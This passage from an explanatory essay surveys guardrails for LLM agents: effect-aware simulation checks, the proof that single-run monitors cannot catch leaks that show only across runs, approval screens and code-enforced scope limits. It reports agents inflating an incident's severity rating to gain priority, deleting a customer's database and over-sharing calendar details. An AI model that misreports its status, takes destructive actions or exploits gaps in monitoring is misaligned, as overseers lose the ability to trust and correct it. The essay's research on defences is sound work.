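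To catch the false rating, a guardrail would have to examine what the call does. An *effect-aware* check predicts the result of an action and tests the result against a rule. Let $s$ be the current state, $T(s,a)$ the state after action $a$, and $I$ a set of conditions that must always hold. The check allows the action only if

$$T(s,a) \text{ satisfies } I.$$

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) presents a system of this kind called Sentinel, which is different from Meta's program of the same name. The paper is about actions that look proper to the agent because it can't see the facts that make them violations. Sentinel keeps a map of the organisation's people, data and relationships. It applies each proposed action to a simulated copy of the map, checks the outcome, and allows the action, blocks it or asks for clarification.

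In tests, Sentinel clearly outperformed a filter that checked only message content. Wu and Gong call the test conditions favourable because the system already had the relevant facts. A company would have to collect those facts and keep them current, which may be most of the work.

An effect-aware check could help with some of the accidents described earlier. In the rebuilt Replit incident, running the tests on a copy of the database would have shown the customer's records disappearing. The effects of an email are harder to predict because they depend on what the recipient does next.

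Predicting the effect would not be enough to catch the false severity rating. The simulation would show the other incident losing its slot, but a real emergency should have the same effect. The check would also need the incident's true severity from a source other than the agent that benefits from the rating. Kanchi leaves this open, along with how to tell harmful behaviour from legitimate competition.

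### Why local checks do not add up

An agent's behaviour as a whole can break a rule even if every call passes its check. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes failures that a better monitor can catch from those that no monitor of a single run can catch without false alarms.

One failure that a guard can catch occurs when an agent shares calendar details in disclosures that are each acceptable but together exceed what the user agreed to. An agent based on the open model Qwen3-30B did this in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose only reduced this to 20 of 60. A guard that kept a running total prevented every such failure and blocked nothing in 120 harmless runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

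The other kind of failure occurs when an agent's choice between permitted actions reveals a secret. Suppose a user asks a scheduling assistant to arrange a meeting and lets it reveal when she is free or busy, but not why. On Monday she has an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers a colleague ten o'clock. If that busy hour had been a confidential job interview and everything else had been the same, the assistant would have offered eleven. Both offers are permitted, since she is free at both times. But the choice between them depends on the secret, so a colleague who knew the assistant's habits could learn something from it.

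For a run $t$ of the assistant on a given request, let $f(t)$ be the free and busy times and $o(t)$ the times it offers. The rule is that for any two runs $t$ and $t'$,

$$f(t) = f(t') \;\Rightarrow\; o(t) = o(t').$$

A single run can't break this rule, because it can only be compared with itself, and $o(t) = o(t)$ always holds. A monitor that looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore can't flag any run, so it misses every violation. A more capable judge or a more detailed log would not change that.

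Pandey and colleagues illustrated this with nine language models as judges. When the judges were given one action at a time, eight never blocked the scheduling example in 30 trials, and the ninth blocked it in three, about as often as it blocked a harmless version. When they were given both runs together, eight detected the violation in all 30 trials and the other detected it in 17. Running all nine judges on each call would have added almost no protection, because none of them would have had both runs to compare.

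A company that wants to enforce such a rule can compare runs, live or in a later audit, or it can accept false alarms. If the model's output is partly random, comparing runs gives only statistical evidence, because two runs may differ by chance. It is simpler to prevent the violation by having the harness give the assistant only the free and busy times. The reasons then can't influence what the assistant offers, but it also can't use them for legitimate purposes.

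The result applies only to rules about how an agent would behave in different circumstances, which is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Pandey and colleagues agree that a monitor can check the user's intent, consent, delegated authority and most rules about the origin of data within a single run, if it records enough. They also found no leaks in 80 scheduling sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6, though the true rate could be as high as about 4%. The logs of the incidents described earlier contain no sign of this kind of failure, but by the same argument, a log of a single run wouldn't.

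The survey of six existing guardrails by Pandey and colleagues should be read with similar caution, because they rated each guardrail from its published design without running it. They concluded that asking a person to approve each call catches none of eight types of failure, whereas ROGUE-AI found no harm with a simulated user approving or rejecting actions. The results differ mainly because Pandey and colleagues assume the person sees only the current action, while ROGUE-AI's simulated user also knew the task. An approval screen that shows the user's original request beside the proposed action should therefore work better than one that shows the action alone.

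### The case for a narrow guarantee

Kanchi warns defenders against treating a crossing rate of zero as full protection. Hong and colleagues accept that symbolic guardrails are not a complete solution, and that some requirements will always need a model's judgement. They argue that code still prevents a large class of violations without making agents less useful, and that relying on a model to prevent them adds risk for little benefit.

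Kanchi's own results support them. The other agent missed an avoidable deadline 29 times in the 120 undefended episodes, compared with once in the 240 defended ones. The remaining harm was a small share of what the agents did to each other without defenses. That share could grow if agents learned to use the permitted route whenever the forbidden one was closed, a possibility Kanchi did not test.

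A narrow guarantee also reduces the work that remains. Once code has ruled out actions on other people's resources, a judge or a human reviewer can concentrate on whether the agent's reports about its own resources are true. Kanchi recommends pairing scope enforcement with such checks. For the severity rating, software could compare the agent's figure with one from a separate monitoring system and hold any increase that system doesn't support.
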